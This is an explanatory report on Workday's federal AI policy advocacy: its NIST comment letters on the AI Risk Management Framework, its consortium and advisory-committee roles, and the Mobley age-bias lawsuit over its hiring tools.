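# Workday's federal AI policy advocacy: the NIST framework, the AI Safety Institute Consortium, and proposals to Congress and the White House

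## Workday and its stake in federal AI rules

Workday, Inc. is a California software company that sells employers cloud applications for personnel records, payroll, financial management, budgeting and recruiting. In *Using the AI Risk Management Framework*, an undated account on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Workday says more than 10,000 organizations use its products, including over half of the Fortune 500. By November 2026 it was telling a federal court that the number had passed 11,500. Since 2018 Workday has pressed the US government for voluntary guidance on managing the risks of artificial intelligence, and for federal law that imposes greater duties on riskier uses.

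Job applicants use Workday's software through an employer's careers page. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes the usual process, based on one applicant's complaint. The applicant sees a posting on a site such as LinkedIn, clicks through to a Workday platform on the employer's website, creates an account, and uploads a resume or types in a work history. Some employers add a Workday-branded assessment or personality test.

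After that, employers can choose to use AI. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on the same lawsuit by the news site Bot Mutiny, describes three AI features. Candidate Skills Match compares a resume with a job posting, Spotlight measures how well an application fits the employer's formal job request, and Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to reconsider. Workday told the court that two different companies built the features and trained them on different data, and that each customer turns them on and configures them. Of the roughly 600 employers that appear in the applicants' declarations, Workday counted 112 that had enabled at least one of the three.

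How much these features decide is in dispute. Workday told the trade publication HR Dive (2026) that its products help customers cope with a growing volume of applicants and keep the focus on human decision-making. The applicant's complaint points to Workday's own website, where the company advertised "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". (To disposition a candidate, in recruiters' language, is to settle the status of the application, which includes rejecting it.)

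### Developers, deployers and the four functions

Most of the policy argument depends on how work is divided between the developer of an AI tool and its deployer. For example, a hospital group might advertise for a billing clerk and get 600 applications. It switches on a Workday feature that compares each resume with the posting and ranks the applicants, then configures the recruiters' screen to show the best matches first. Workday is the developer because it designed and built the tool, and the hospital group is the deployer because it uses the tool on real applicants. A company can be both, and Workday calls itself a deployer whenever it uses an AI tool, bought or built in-house, that interacts with end users.

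If few applicants over fifty appear near the top of the list, the fault may lie in the data on which Workday trained the tool, in the posting, if the hospital group asked for a recent graduate, or in recruiters who never read past the first screen. Workday can fix only the first of these, and the hospital group only the other two. It therefore matters a great deal commercially whether a law requires developers or deployers to test. Workday would pay for testing required of developers, while its customers would pay for testing required of deployers, and some of them may decide that the feature is not worth using.

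NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a guide for organizations on either side of that line. NIST divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage.

To *govern* is to decide who is responsible for the tool. The hospital group would name an executive responsible for it, write down when recruiters may rely on the ranking, and give somebody the authority to turn it off. Workday would do the equivalent for the teams that build and sell it. To *map* is to work out what the tool is for, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. The hospital group might notice that a graduation year reveals an applicant's age, or that a gap in a resume may reflect an illness. To *measure* is to test for those problems, for instance by comparing the share of older and younger applicants who reach the top fifty, and to repeat the test as the tool and the applicants change. To *manage*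 is to act on the results. The hospital group might rewrite the posting, ask Workday for a correction, keep the ranking for some jobs only, or stop using it. Governing supports the other three functions, since test results are of little use unless someone is responsible for reading them.

Bias in hiring tools is hard to measure. Workday told HR Dive that its recruiting tools are not trained to use, or even identify, characteristics such as race, age or disability. Their rankings could still be skewed, because other details in a resume can indicate age or health. Leaving out these characteristics can also deprive a tester of the data needed to check for bias. In November 2026, Bot Mutiny reported, Workday argued that the applicants' expert had not analyzed age at all, because the data the two sides exchanged contained no ages.

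The AI RMF also leaves the hardest judgment to the user, which is how large a gap between older and younger applicants is too large. Two employers could follow the framework in good faith, find the same gap, and act differently.

### From an act of Congress to version 1.0

NIST, part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance and conducts measurement research. It cannot fine a company for ignoring the AI RMF. The framework is voluntary because Congress directed NIST to work with the public and private sectors on a voluntary risk management framework for trustworthy AI. That directive was in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which became law in January 2021.

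NIST began with a request for information (RFI), a public notice inviting written comments, published in the Federal Register (2021) on July 29, 2021. It listed eight attributes it thought the framework should have, including being risk-based, focused on outcomes, voluntary and non-prescriptive, adaptable to organizations of any size, and compatible with whatever laws applied to the user. NIST wanted a catalog of outcomes and approaches to choose from, and it named its earlier Cybersecurity Framework and Privacy Framework as models for the process.

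Before companies answered the RFI, NIST had already announced that the framework would be voluntary and risk-based, and Congress had in part ordered this. Agreement between a letter asking for such a framework and the finished text is therefore weak evidence of influence. Agreement on a more specific request is better evidence if NIST had left the point open or first drafted it differently. Workday's letters to NIST contain both kinds of request.

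The drafting took about eighteen months from the RFI. The law firm Wiley gives the early dates in *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* (2022). NIST held a first workshop in October 2021, released a concept paper on December 13, 2021, and published the first full draft on March 17, 2022. At a second workshop at the end of that month, participants were still debating how to define "risk" and "AI" and who the framework's readers should be. Comments on the draft were due by April 29. NIST released a second draft in August 2022 and version 1.0 in January 2023. Outsiders had a text to respond to at each stage, so a reader today can compare a comment letter with the draft it addressed and the draft that followed.

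Companies receive no certificate for adopting the AI RMF. In a note attached to Workday's account, NIST says it does not validate or endorse any organization or how it uses the framework. A company can still use the framework to reassure buyers, and Workday says it does so with its enterprise customers.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and technology and coordinates policy across federal agencies. Unlike NIST, it does not write technical standards. Alondra Nelson, then OSTP's acting director, spoke at NIST's workshop in March 2022 and encouraged the move from principles to practices. White House officials were preparing a "Bill of Rights" for AI at the time. For a company like Workday, NIST is the place to argue about how an organization should manage risk, while OSTP is one place to argue about what the administration should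 ask of Congress and the agencies.

### A lawsuit and a federal customer

Workday's legal exposure comes chiefly from one case, *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none, and that one rejection came within an hour of an application he sent at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that the screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed part of an amended one that July. She rejected the claims of intentional discrimination and the theory that Workday is an employment agency. She kept the claims of disparate impact, meaning that a practice neutral on its face falls harder on a protected group, and held that Workday could be liable as an agent of employers who had delegated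 to it their usual task of rejecting or advancing candidates. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants so that they could join the age claim (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). In March 2026 she ruled that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age discrimination law, and in July she refused Workday an early appeal (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). Between those two rulings she let claims under California employment law go ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On November 10, 2026, Bot Mutiny reported, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse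 the wider classes that the plaintiffs want, which it estimates could include millions of applicants. Workday argues that employers made every decision and that, for most of those who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the tools discriminate.

Workday had argued that any gap in the law was for the legislature to fill. In her July 2024 order, Lin answered that Congress had already filled it by including "any agent" of an employer in the definition of an employer. She saw nothing in the statutes that treats an automated agent differently from a human one, and warned that such a distinction could "potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". On her reading, a developer of hiring software may owe duties under civil rights law even if Congress never passes an AI statute. A new statute could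 still be valuable to Workday if it specified the duties of developers and employers, but whether it would also reduce the company's liability would depend on the drafting.

The lawsuit cannot explain why Workday started, though, because the company was urging federal action on AI about five years before Mobley filed. At most, the case has given Workday more reason to seek that action. State laws have too. Several states have passed laws against discrimination by automated systems in employment, and each adds duties for a company that sells the same software nationwide. Federal enforcement has meanwhile moved the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.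 The order was addressed to agencies, and Lin let Mobley's private suit expand three weeks later.

The government is also a customer, and Workday wants much more of its business. The company entered the federal market in 2021 and launched a subsidiary, Workday Government, in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *Workday Government has Trump's HR overhaul in mind* (2026). The Energy Department became its first cabinet-level customer that fall. Rob Enslin, Workday's president, told FedScoop that the federal unit was probably the company's largest engineering investment ever.

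Workday has not yet secured a far larger piece of federal business. In 2025 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, gave Workday a contract for human resources services without competition, then cancelled it about a week later. The reason was still unclear in April 2026, when FedScoop's *Energy Department eyes AI-enabled self-service features for workforce* (2026) reported that agencies run around 120 separate core personnel systems and that the administration wants to move them to a single one within two years. By then the personnel office had opened the work to competition. In late April it had not named a winner, and reports suggested that Workday was still being considered.

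Workday already refers to federal AI policy when promoting its products for government use. It plans to release an AI agent in March 2027 that will process federal hirings, promotions, transfers and departures. Lynn Martin, who runs Workday Government, told FedScoop that the company was designing the agent to comply with the government's thinking on responsible AI, and mentioned the White House's AI framework. A vendor whose internal controls already follow NIST's guidance would probably gain if agencies wrote that guidance into their contracts. However, neither the cancelled award nor the Energy Department's purchase shows that Workday's policy work won it a sale.

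Workday had good reasons to want a say in federal AI rules, but those reasons don't show that it influenced them. A comment letter establishes what Workday asked for and when. It can suggest influence only when compared with the drafts before and after it, and even then other commenters may have made the same request. A membership list shows that Workday had a seat, but not what its people said there or whether anyone listened. The company's own accounts, including the one on NIST's website, are good evidence of what Workday wants customers and officials to know about it, but much weaker evidence of how its tools treat job applicants.

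## Workday's comment letters to NIST, 2019 to 2022

Workday sent NIST at least six sets of comments on artificial intelligence between June 2019 and September 2022. The first two were about a federal plan for AI standards, and the rest were about the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The two 2022 letters are the most useful for testing whether Workday influenced the framework, because each responded to a full draft.

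### Two letters on a standards plan

In May 2019 NIST asked the public how federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards for AI. Workday's *Response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Request for Information* (2019), dated June 10, makes two main requests. Workday wanted NIST to define machine learning, robotics, data analytics and other technologies separately instead of treating "AI" as one thing, since each has its own risks. It also wanted standards to match the risk of a particular use, noting that software that improves supply-chain management has a different risk profile from a tool that predicts strokes from heart-rate data. Workday said that some uses might need rigorous standards or even regulation, that others carried so little risk that writing standards for them would waste resources, and that federal statutes already covered others.

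Workday added that NIST should distinguish tools that directly affect consumers from tools used inside businesses. That distinction suits a company that sells to businesses, but it fits hiring software badly because the buyer is an employer and the person affected is an applicant. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) instead suggests a higher initial priority for systems that train on personal data or whose outputs affect people, directly or indirectly, which includes a tool that ranks resumes, whoever buys it. The framework also keeps "AI" as a single term, defined broadly to cover any machine-based system that generates predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of objectives, and leaves users to record which kind they have.

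The second letter, Workday's *Comments on the National Institute of Standards and Technology's Draft* (2019), is dated June but responds to a draft plan that NIST released on July 2. Workday asked NIST to add one action to the plan, a NIST-led collaborative process to write a voluntary framework that would help organizations "assess, manage, promote, and communicate AI trustworthiness". Workday's models were NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which it called the de facto standard in that field, and the Privacy Framework that NIST was then preparing. NIST opened a project matching this description to public comment two years later.

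Workday may not have been the first to suggest the framework. In a January 2022 letter to NIST, BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade group for business software companies, wrote that it had long supported a NIST-led process to develop an AI risk management framework, and cited its response to the 2019 standards inquiry (BSA, 2022). NIST lists that response under June 10, the same day as Workday's first letter, which did not propose a framework. By BSA's account, then, it supported the idea some weeks before Workday proposed it. BSA and Workday were not independent, however, because BSA's response named Workday as a member. BSA (2019) also commented on the July draft.

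The 2019 letters support Workday's current claim that it was "an early champion" of the framework. They don't show that Workday originated the idea, which was fairly obvious because NIST had already run the same kind of process for cybersecurity.

### August 2021: governance, flexibility and Europe

In August 2021, Workday answered NIST's request for information on the AI RMF (Workday, 2021). The company expected the framework to become the basis for later American rules, including eventual regulation, which helps explain why it would argue over the wording of a voluntary document. The letter also outlines Workday's own regulatory scheme.

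NIST had asked whether the framework should cover governance, and Workday strongly favored including it. Without a governance program, Workday argued, AI risk management is "a constellation of tools and practices implemented unevenly". It wanted senior executives to oversee AI development, and a compliance team to carry out impact assessments, keep documentation and train staff, with the details depending on an organization's size. By December, NIST's concept paper had "govern" as one of its four functions.

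Workday's request for flexibility is even weaker evidence. Workday called a prescriptive, "one-size-fits-all" approach unworkable, and version 1.0 uses nearly the same phrase, but NIST had already described the framework as non-prescriptive in the request Workday was answering.

Workday saw the European Union's proposed AI Act as a reason to hurry. The Act would require risk-management systems for the AI uses it covered, and Workday argued that the United States and the EU could not harmonize their approaches if the United States had none. The initial draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, dated March 17, 2022, has a chart matching its vocabulary to that of the proposed Act, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's recommendation on AI, and a US executive order. NIST kept the chart in the second draft but left it out of version 1.0, where it commits more generally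 to aligning the framework with international standards.

### An objection that NIST met and then reversed

Workday also commented on the concept paper. It probably used those comments to object to a single category of "sociotechnical" risk, meaning risk that arises from people and institutions as well as from software. In its next letter, Workday said it had raised that objection before.

NIST's initial draft sorted the qualities of trustworthy AI into three classes. Accuracy and reliability were technical characteristics, which NIST described as under the direct control of designers and developers. Privacy and the management of bias were socio-technical characteristics, and fairness was a guiding principle. Workday welcomed the scheme and said it addressed the company's concerns. A vendor had reason to like it, because it separated what a developer controls from what depends on how people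 use the tool, and it put bias in the latter group. Five months later NIST dropped the classes. Version 1.0 describes all the characteristics of trustworthy AI as "socio-technical system attributes".

### The six main requests of 2022

Workday (2022) responded to the initial draft in April with three main requests. NIST released the second draft, *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), on August 18. Workday (2022) responded in September with three more requests, and version 1.0 followed in January 2023.

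| Workday's request | NIST's next text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April: include impact assessments | Second draft names them in several places | Match |
| April: acknowledge that responsibility is shared | Second draft refers to "the shared responsibility of all AI actors" | Match |
| April: clarify that audits may be internal | Second draft lets internal experts make assessments, but does not define "audit" | Partial match |
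| September: explain how to apply the framework through impact assessments | Version 1.0 has one new reference to assessing impacts and one fewer to "impact assessments" | Little change in the framework itself |
| September: say how to make a human in the loop work | Version 1.0 has new outcomes on human roles and oversight | Match, with warnings |
| September: cover risks that arise from deployment | Version 1.0 mentions customers who lack sufficient safeguards | Close match |

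Some smaller requests had mixed results. In April Workday welcomed further detail on "implementation tiers", which NIST had suggested in its concept paper, but NIST never added them. Workday also wanted guidance for organizations that already used the cybersecurity and privacy frameworks. Another trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), also asked NIST to link the three frameworks. Version 1.0 contains a short passage on how the older frameworks can inform use of the new one.

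### Impact assessments

An impact assessment is a developer's or deployer's documented review of an AI tool's risks and safeguards. NIST's initial draft did not mention impact assessments by name. Workday argued that organizations already used them for privacy and environmental protection and could apply them at every stage of an AI tool's life. In the second draft, NIST wrote that impact assessments "can help AI actors understand potential impacts or harms within specific contexts", and it made them one basis for deciding which risks to act on.

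The April letter appears to have led to this, but there are two other good explanations. BSA had asked for the same thing in January and went further, requesting a separate category for impact assessments within the govern function. NIST had also already recommended impact assessments in its own guidance on AI bias, as Workday pointed out, so it may simply have been making two of its documents consistent.

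In September Workday asked NIST to explain how organizations could use impact assessments to put the framework into practice, perhaps in the Playbook, the framework's companion guide of suggested actions. In version 1.0, NIST added processes "to assess potential impacts" to its description of the govern function, but in the manage function it shortened "impact assessments and other analytical output" to "assessments and other analytical output". It did not add BSA's proposed separate category.

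### Internal and external audits

Workday argued for impact assessments partly by arguing against relying on outside auditors. In April it urged NIST to clarify that an organization's own personnel may conduct an audit. It wrote that external audits can be "a valuable mark of trust" in privacy and cybersecurity, and in June 2019 it had cited its own third-party audit reports as evidence of how it protects customers' data. But those fields have mature technical standards, which AI lacked, and Workday called AI audits "an unproven tool" of varying quality.

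Suppose the hospital group hires an auditor to examine the tool that ranks its applicants. The auditor has to decide which groups to compare, whether to count everyone on the list or only the top fifty, and how large a gap counts as a failure. With no agreed standard, a second auditor could choose differently and pass a tool that the first had failed. BSA later added that companies can pick auditors whose criteria they prefer, and that no professional bodies hold AI auditors to ethical standards. NIST listed "underdeveloped software testing standards" among the risks specific to AI, and Workday quoted this back to NIST in September as a reason to favor impact assessments for now.

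Immature standards weaken an internal review as much as an outside audit. A vendor assessing its own product has to make the same choices about groups and gaps, and it has a commercial interest in the result. An outside auditor may be inconsistent, but can at least report a result the vendor would rather not hear. In both the second draft and version 1.0 of its framework, NIST credited independent review with mitigating "internal biases and potential conflicts of interest". If audits are too unreliable to depend on, that is a much stronger argument for writing standards quickly than for leaving the examination to the company that sells the tool.

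NIST's wording moved in Workday's direction. The initial draft said that "ideally" either an independent third party or experts other than the front-line developers would evaluate whether a system's benefits outweighed its risks, so NIST had accepted internal reviewers before Workday wrote. The second draft put the internal experts first, followed by "and/or independent assessors", and dropped "auditing" from the list of activities that an organization's policies should cover. By version 1.0, NIST had changed "ongoing audits or monitoring" to "ongoing testing or monitoring", and said that independent review "can improve" testing rather than that it "improves" testing. None of these changes is the clarification that Workday requested, but a vendor that prefers internal review would find version 1.0 more acceptable than the initial draft.

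### A human in the loop

Many employers rely on a human in the loop, a person who reviews an AI tool's output and makes the final decision. NIST warned in the second draft that organizations often leave it unclear what this person is supposed to oversee. Responsibility tends to fall on subject-matter experts who did not help develop the system and may be unable to supervise it.

Workday conceded in September that no single practice is a cure-all, but said a human in the loop can provide oversight and accountability for harms. It asked NIST to explain how to fix the problems it had described. Workday suggested that developers and employers give users enough information to operate a system as intended, and that deployers set clear lines of responsibility and put safeguards in place.

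Version 1.0 has three relevant outcomes that were not in the second draft. Organizations should have policies that "define and differentiate roles and responsibilities" for people who work with and oversee AI, processes to ensure that operators are proficient, and documented processes for human oversight. These outcomes are a fair answer to the request. NIST also gave more reason to doubt human oversight, warning in an appendix that AI can amplify human biases under some conditions, so that a person and an AI together make more biased decisions than either would alone. It adds that how far people feel able to challenge an AI tool's output needs further study.

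The doubts matter in hiring because a recruiter with 600 applications may read only the fifty ranked highest and reject the rest unopened. The recruiter would formally have made every decision, but the ranking would have determined most of them. Naming the recruiter as the responsible human also places responsibility on Workday's customer, and Workday has since argued in the *Mobley* case that employers made every decision.

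### What a vendor can see

Several of these requests rest on a claim Workday made in April, that software providers typically lack "full visibility into how their customers are using their AI tools" because of technical limits and contracts, including data protection requirements. The deployer knows the workplace and deals directly with the people affected. Workday therefore asked NIST to acknowledge that developers, deployers and end users share responsibility, and that their roles vary with the commercial relationship. In September it added that deployers can create risks no developer foresaw, and complained that NIST was concentrating on the risks posed by third-party vendors.

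A skeptic would answer that this moves duties from the vendor to its customers, and that the vendor's limited visibility is partly its own choice. Workday writes the software and helps shape the contracts. In *Mobley*, it was able to count how many of the employers at issue had switched on at least one of three AI features. That count does not show what recruiters did with the features, so it does not refute Workday. But a vendor with thousands of customers could in principle compare a tool's results across many employers, which no single customer can do.

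The skeptic's case is weaker against Workday's letters as a whole than against the April letter alone. The scheme Workday outlined in 2021 would have required developers to assess each system they create and tell deployers about its known limitations. NIST's first change to its text also did not favor vendors. The initial draft held "individual human operators and their organizations" accountable for outcomes, which suggests deployers. In the second draft, NIST instead made everyone involved, including developers, share responsibility.

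In comments on the same initial draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also urged NIST to acknowledge "a responsibility shared by developers, deployers, and users of AI systems". Workday's letter contains the same phrase, with "that is" added before "shared" and "end-users" in place of "users". The sentences are so similar that the two organizations probably coordinated or drew on a common text, and the second draft does not show which of them NIST heeded.

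Workday's September request about deployment matches the framework's final wording more closely than any other request in its letters. In the second draft, NIST had written that risk is harder to measure and manage depending on how third-party systems "are used or integrated" into products. Workday asked it to cover deployment with "insufficient administrative and technical safeguards". Within four months, NIST had changed the sentence in version 1.0 to refer to how "customers" use or integrate such systems, "particularly without sufficient internal governance structures and technical safeguards". NIST also added that developers "often will not have information about how the system may be used". If any of the letters affected the framework, they most likely did so here.

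Workday was not alone even on this point. Chris McClean, commenting on NIST's second draft for the consulting firm Avanade, said it was odd to open the same discussion with vendors' measurement methods. Months earlier he had objected that the initial draft seemed to imply that most AI risks stem from building a system rather than from using it. Amazon Web Services also proposed changes to the second draft. NIST held a public workshop in October 2022, after Workday's last letter. Many others commented on the framework. NIST's alphabetical list, *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*, has more than twenty entries under A to C alone.

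That revision did not entirely favor vendors. In the same paragraph as the new line about customers, NIST warned that a developer "may not be transparent about the risk metrics or methodologies it used". It also added an outcome calling for organizations to document the risks that remain for "downstream acquirers of AI systems". Developers like Workday would have to do much of that work.

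## Consortium and committee seats, and Workday's own use of the framework

NIST still lacked good ways to test the systems covered by the AI RMF when it published version 1.0 of the framework. In November 2023 it invited outside organizations to help through what became the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), and Workday joined. By then a Workday executive was serving on a federal advisory committee that promoted the framework, and the company was using the framework itself.

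### A seat in the consortium

NIST wanted to build "a new measurement science" for AI, meaning proven methods and metrics that many organizations could share. NIST's invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), gave priority to the most advanced systems, such as large general-purpose models, so resume-ranking software was not the main target. But NIST also asked members for expertise in AI governance, AI fairness, workforce skills and psychometrics (the measurement of abilities and traits), all of which matter in hiring.

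Joining the consortium was fairly easy. An organization sent a letter describing the role it would play, the expertise it would bring and the products or data it would use. NIST chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and each new member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint work with a federal laboratory. NIST warned that it might not use everything members offered. Workday's membership is therefore not evidence that NIST valued its views above anyone else's.

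Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium in February 2024, with more than 200 members. It was part of the new US AI Safety Institute within NIST, and NIST expected it to help write guidelines on managing risk, evaluating what AI systems can do, and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. NIST's published list of first members includes Workday and Eightfold AI, which also sells hiring software, as well as BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council, two trade groups that had commented on the AI RMF drafts. It also includes likely critics of hiring software, among them the AFL-CIO's Technology Institute (a provisional member), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, and O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing, which sells the kind of outside audit that Workday had called unproven.

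By December 2024 the consortium had more than 290 members and was working in five areas: generative AI risk management, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and model safety and security. That month members met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*, they presented work on the misuse of AI in chemistry and biology, on safeguards against misuse, and on a voluntary template for reporting how an organization manages the risks of generative AI. The template is closest to Workday's interests. NIST's summary does not name the presenters or mention hiring.

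A web search found no Workday announcement of its membership and no consortium work credited to the company. Other members publicized their seats; Eightfold AI (2024), for example, issued a press release on February 8. Workday may still have contributed a good deal out of public view. NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that the agency had not shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. The summary of the December meeting is a partial exception. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether Workday's staff drafted text, supplied data or only listened.

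### The consortium after 2025

The second Trump administration changed what it asked of consortium members before it renamed the consortium. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised agreement, in a story EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias'*. The new agreement dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST expected of members and made "reducing ideological bias" a priority. Fairness had been one of the most relevant subjects on the original list for Workday, which sells hiring tools.

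According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The administration has since renamed it again, using the president's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a body that tests commercial systems for risks to national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Little of this agenda concerns software that sorts job applications. On November 8, 2026, an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Sixteen days after the story, the center asked for public comment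 on a new draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so it has resumed publishing at least some of its work.

The consortium seems to have been quiet for some time. On May 29, 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption, and announced six task groups. In its July *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August.

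Two of the six groups could matter to Workday. One will prepare early drafts of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. Workday has an interest in this work because it said in 2022 that it distrusted outside audits for lack of mature standards. The other will produce templates for documenting datasets, models and systems, and Workday already gives customers data sheets about its AI tools. NIST has not said in its announcement or FAQs which members will join which group.

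Workday is still a member of the consortium, according to the list that NIST updated on October 20, 2026. The list has about 190 entries, roughly a hundred fewer than the number of members NIST reported at the end of 2024. BSA and the Information Technology Industry Council are still listed, but Eightfold AI, the AFL-CIO institute, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and O'Neil Risk Consulting are not. Existing members had to sign an amendment to stay in the renamed consortium, which may account for some of the missing names, but the list does not show who has signed.

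Outsiders may learn even less from consortium members in future. The amendment gives members a fixed statement to use when they mention the consortium in public, and NIST tells them to add nothing to it. The statement includes a line that NIST does not endorse any product. Members may repost NIST's announcements, but they must send NIST the draft of any op-ed for clearance.

### The National AI Advisory Committee

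Sayan Chakraborty, Workday's co-president when NIST launched the AI RMF, had a more visible role. In 2022 he was appointed to the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of 26 people from industry, universities and civil society who advised the president and the White House office that coordinated federal AI policy. The committee first met that May.

A year later, in its first report, NAIAC (2023) made adoption of the AI RMF the first of its 24 recommended actions. It wanted the White House to encourage federal agencies to use the framework or something similar. It proposed an executive order to start a pilot at three or more agencies, which would report within a year on what had and had not worked. The committee also wanted the government to promote the framework abroad and give NIST more money for AI work.

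For private companies, the committee suggested training, sharing good practices, and stronger incentives. The government could attach conditions to federal funding, and the Office of Management and Budget could guide agencies to buy from contractors that had adopted the AI RMF or a similar framework. Congress had ordered NIST to keep the framework voluntary, but adopting it would then become a condition of doing business with the government for some companies. Workday, which later called for federal vendors to adopt the framework, stood to gain from such a condition.

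Hiring appears in the report mainly as an example. The committee warned that AI used to attract and retain workers could spread historical discrimination "at unprecedented speed and scale". In a footnote, it mentioned a possible hiring "profile", a version of the AI RMF adapted to hiring. It also asked for enough resources to enforce civil rights law where AI is involved, a request one might not expect from a hiring-software vendor.

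None of this can be credited to Chakraborty. Five working groups drafted the report, with each member serving on two. The full committee presented the result as its consensus but added that it did not necessarily represent the complete opinion of any member or member's organization. The members also included Victoria Espinel, BSA's chief executive, and Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, so both the software industry and organized labor had people on the committee. Support for the AI RMF was not unusual among the members. The committee wrote that members of Congress, civil rights organizations and industry had all received the framework well, and it praised the work of NIST, which was responsible for administering the committee.

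Besides Chakraborty's name, the only trace of Workday is in the acknowledgments, where the committee thanked more than thirty people whose support had made its work possible, including Chandler Morse, a Workday public policy executive. This suggests that Workday's policy staff helped, but the acknowledgment gives no details.

### How Workday says it uses the framework

NIST's website carries Workday's account of using the AI RMF, which Workday has called the agency's first case study of industry adoption. According to that account, the work began when the company's privacy and data engineering team compared the AI RMF with Workday's common control framework, its existing set of internal controls. For each category and subcategory of the AI RMF, the team looked for a matching control or process and noted where Workday needed to improve.

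Workday's responsible AI team then brought together staff from several departments to write new guidelines and to change how the company rates the risk of a product. They based the guidelines and the new risk ratings on the AI RMF, the company's ethics principles and NIST's guidance on bias in AI. The product, legal, privacy and responsible AI teams also wrote down who was responsible for what and how they would communicate.

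An AI advisory board now oversees these teams. Its members include the chief legal, technology and compliance officers and senior leaders from product, technology, public policy and diversity. The board approves new parts of the responsible AI program and handles hard cases that staff refer to it. Workday also separated the reporting lines of the people who build AI and those who govern it, so that reviewers don't have to raise doubts about a tool with the manager who wants to release it.

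Workday buys AI tools as well as building them, and it wrote a questionnaire for vendors about how they develop and use their AI. As a buyer, Workday is in roughly the same position as its customers, who have to judge a product from what its developer tells them.

Most of these steps belong to the framework's *govern* function, though the product risk ratings involve some *mapping*. Workday lists clearer reporting lines, new documents and a new board among its results. It gives no test results for any tool and no example of a product it changed, delayed or dropped because of the framework. If the hospital group from the earlier example read the account before switching on the ranking feature, it would learn that Workday has a procedure for rating the feature's risk, but not what rating the feature received or whether older applicants tend to rank lower.

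It is also unclear how much the framework changed Workday. The company's program closely resembles the one it had proposed to NIST in August 2021. Workday may have built the program because of the AI RMF, or used the AI RMF to organize and explain something it intended to build anyway. Workday says the framework refined and strengthened its approach, but NIST does not validate or endorse any organization's use of the framework.

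### The 2025 attestation

On June 12, 2025, Workday (2025) announced that two outside firms had checked its program. Coalfire, a cybersecurity firm, had attested to the program's alignment with the AI RMF, and Schellman, an assessor, had certified it under ISO 42001. This International Organization for Standardization standard sets requirements for an "Artificial Intelligence Management System", meaning the policies and processes an organization uses to run and continually improve its AI work. The AI RMF attestation is Coalfire's judgment and does not mean that NIST approved the program.

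Mandy Pote of Coalfire said that Workday had explained the design of its program and supplied "clear documentation and evidence" of its risk practices. An outside assessor's statement is better evidence than Workday's own word. It also partly answers the complaint that companies adopt voluntary frameworks only on paper, since an assessor who asks for evidence may discover that a company hasn't followed its policy. But Workday chose both firms, and Schellman's representative called his firm Workday's "trusted partner" in the release. BSA's warning about companies picking their own auditors applies here too, although ISO 42001 gives assessors a common set of requirements.

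Workday claimed more than its assessors did in their quoted remarks. It said in the release that the step "directly addresses any concerns" about how it identifies and mitigates AI risks to human rights and safety. On its blog, Workday said the evaluations validated its commitment to high standards, "including fairness testing". It did not say which tools it had tested, on which applicants, or what it had found.

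An assessor of a governance program examines a company's procedures. For a tool that ranks applicants, the assessor might ask whether Workday requires a bias test, whether somebody ran it, and who read the result. Measuring bias requires looking at how the tool ranked actual applicants. Suppose that 200 of the hospital group's 600 applicants are over fifty, and that five of them reach the top fifty places. That is 2.5 percent of the older applicants, compared with about 11 percent of the younger ones. The gap would not by itself prove discrimination, because the two groups might differ in relevant experience, but it would call for an explanation. It could exist even if Workday had followed all its procedures, because the company might have tested the tool on different applicants or set a tolerance that allowed the gap.

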